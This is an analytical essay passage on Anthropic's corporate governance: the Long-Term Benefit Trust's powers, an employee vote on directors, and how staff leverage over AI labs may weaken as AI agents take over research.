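So Mowshowitz is right on the most important point. The Trust cannot assemble a majority of directors whom the founders, the nominating committee and the staff all oppose. But "overrule" overstates what these groups can do through this vote. The Trust can replace its other three directors as it likes, and can remove the designated director for misconduct. Staff can reject the Trust's choice but cannot choose a director themselves. Directors also owe legal duties to the company and need not vote with whoever elected them.

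The founders also cannot call a staff vote by themselves, because the nominating committee must first refuse its approval. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't have to leave nominations to independent directors, and founders may sit on that committee. If the Trust's directors held most of the committee's seats, it might never trigger a staff vote.

Earlier versions of the Trust had a different restraint. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the Trust, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act against the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter at that stage, found that changing the Trust's powers in the charter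 also required the support of 75% of the board. Once the Trust had elected three of the five directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree. By autumn 2026, loops could find no provision in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and presumed that any such power was in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

### Whether the employee vote makes Anthropic safer

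Staff can use this vote only against a decision of the Trust, not against the founders or management. The Trust is the only body in the structure whose members have no financial stake in the share price. The vote therefore lets staff check their company's overseers, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of a staff check want.

Its effect on safety depends on which side is more cautious. The Trust exists for cases in which caution and profit conflict. For example, the staff might have to decide after the trustees appoint a designated director who is likely to delay a very profitable model and the nominating committee objects. An employee with $10 million in vested shares who expects the delay to cut the share price by 30% would have to vote for a $3 million loss to support the director. Many employees might also trust Amodei more than four trustees they have never met. OpenAI's staff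 sided with their chief executive against a board that could not or would not explain itself, and the trustees might have confidential reasons they could not share with 5,300 people.

The trustees could also turn out to be less cautious than staff. The four in office at the listing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of them built a career on AI safety. Mowshowitz called the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a harsher complaint, that the Trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. If the trustees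 tried to remove a director who kept asking awkward questions about model testing, the thousands of employees who work with the models every day might be better judges of the matter than the trustees.

Any independent body that appoints its own members also needs some restraint. Fortune (2026) compared the Trust with the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. One critic of that arrangement told Fortune that "basically these people could do whatever they wanted." The board's political stands led seven American states to sell pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. A board that nobody can remove could do much more harm at an AI lab.

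If someone has to restrain the trustees, staff are a better choice than investors. A pension fund has little reason to care about Anthropic beyond its return, while at least some employees joined because of the risks. But the employee vote probably makes Anthropic slightly less safe than an unrestrained Trust would, because it would matter most in a dispute over a costly delay, when the voters would be the ones losing money. That judgement could change when the founders leave. Lichtenberg reported that their special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, and a staff vote would be one of the few ways left to resist a bad appointment.

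Voting has a big advantage over resigning or signing a letter, because staff who vote by secret ballot risk neither their unvested shares nor their manager's goodwill. Anthropic could let staff start a vote, for example when a few hundred of them want the board to reconsider a release. Amodei could also promise in advance not to campaign among employees in a dispute with the Trust, since he is popular with them and they might otherwise side with him before hearing the trustees' case.

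### When AI systems do more of the research

The staff leverage described in the Brookings essay comes entirely from a shortage of people, which the labs are trying to end. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI systems that build better ones. More than half of the staff who answered the company's August 2026 poll expected AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030.

Output per person is already rising. Code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose 67% with Claude Code, and a lab with the same gain could lose 40 of every 100 engineers and still complete as many changes as before. Code changes are a crude measure of research, but Anthropic's sales staff have become more productive too.

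How much a walkout harms a lab depends on whether its AI agents can work without people. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers stop work. If people do all the research, the lab loses a fifth of its output. If agents do 80% of it and need no supervision, the walkout affects only the 20% done by people, and the lab loses 4% of its output. But if every agent needs a person to set its tasks and check its results, and the researchers who stay are already fully occupied, the agents directed by the 200 stop working too, and the lab again loses a fifth of its output.

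For now, the need for supervision seems to be a real constraint, because Wilmers and colleagues found that staff would need a long time to read everything their agents write. A lab facing a walkout could read less and let the agents keep working, which would protect its output but make the work more dangerous. Safety researchers who threaten to leave have to consider that their absence might cause this.

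Automation can also keep staff from finding out about a danger. If agents run thousands of experiments and write the summaries, an alarming result that somebody would have seen when people ran the experiments may reach one person or nobody. If labs also adopt designs whose reasoning people can't read, as the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI feared, employees could be working with a dangerous system and have no evidence to show their colleagues.

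The Brookings investor expected the opposite, writing that the power of AI talent "will only grow over time as the power of these technologies grows". There are decent reasons to think so. Competitors have the same tools, so a lab that loses 40 of every 100 engineers may match its past output and still fall far behind a rival that kept all of its engineers. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents is worth more to a lab than one who works alone. And 50 people who between them understand an entire training run could agree on a demand much more easily than 5,000 could. Turner's view that losing ten people, or even one, might make Google care also supports the investor's prediction.

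Both predictions could come true, one after the other. While people are still needed to direct AI systems, each researcher becomes more valuable and harder to lose. Once AI can also choose the experiments and judge the results, a lab could lose most of its researchers and hardly slow down. Staff might therefore have the least power to check their company at about the time when its mistakes could do the most harm.

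Employees who expect this have a reason to bargain early for protections that would still work once their labour is no longer scarce. A promise from management would not be enough, as Google's staff discovered. An employee-elected board director would last longer, as would a contract that lets an outside auditor delay a release. Google's nine engineers could hold up a military project because nobody else was ready to build the air gap, which an AI agent might now build in an afternoon.
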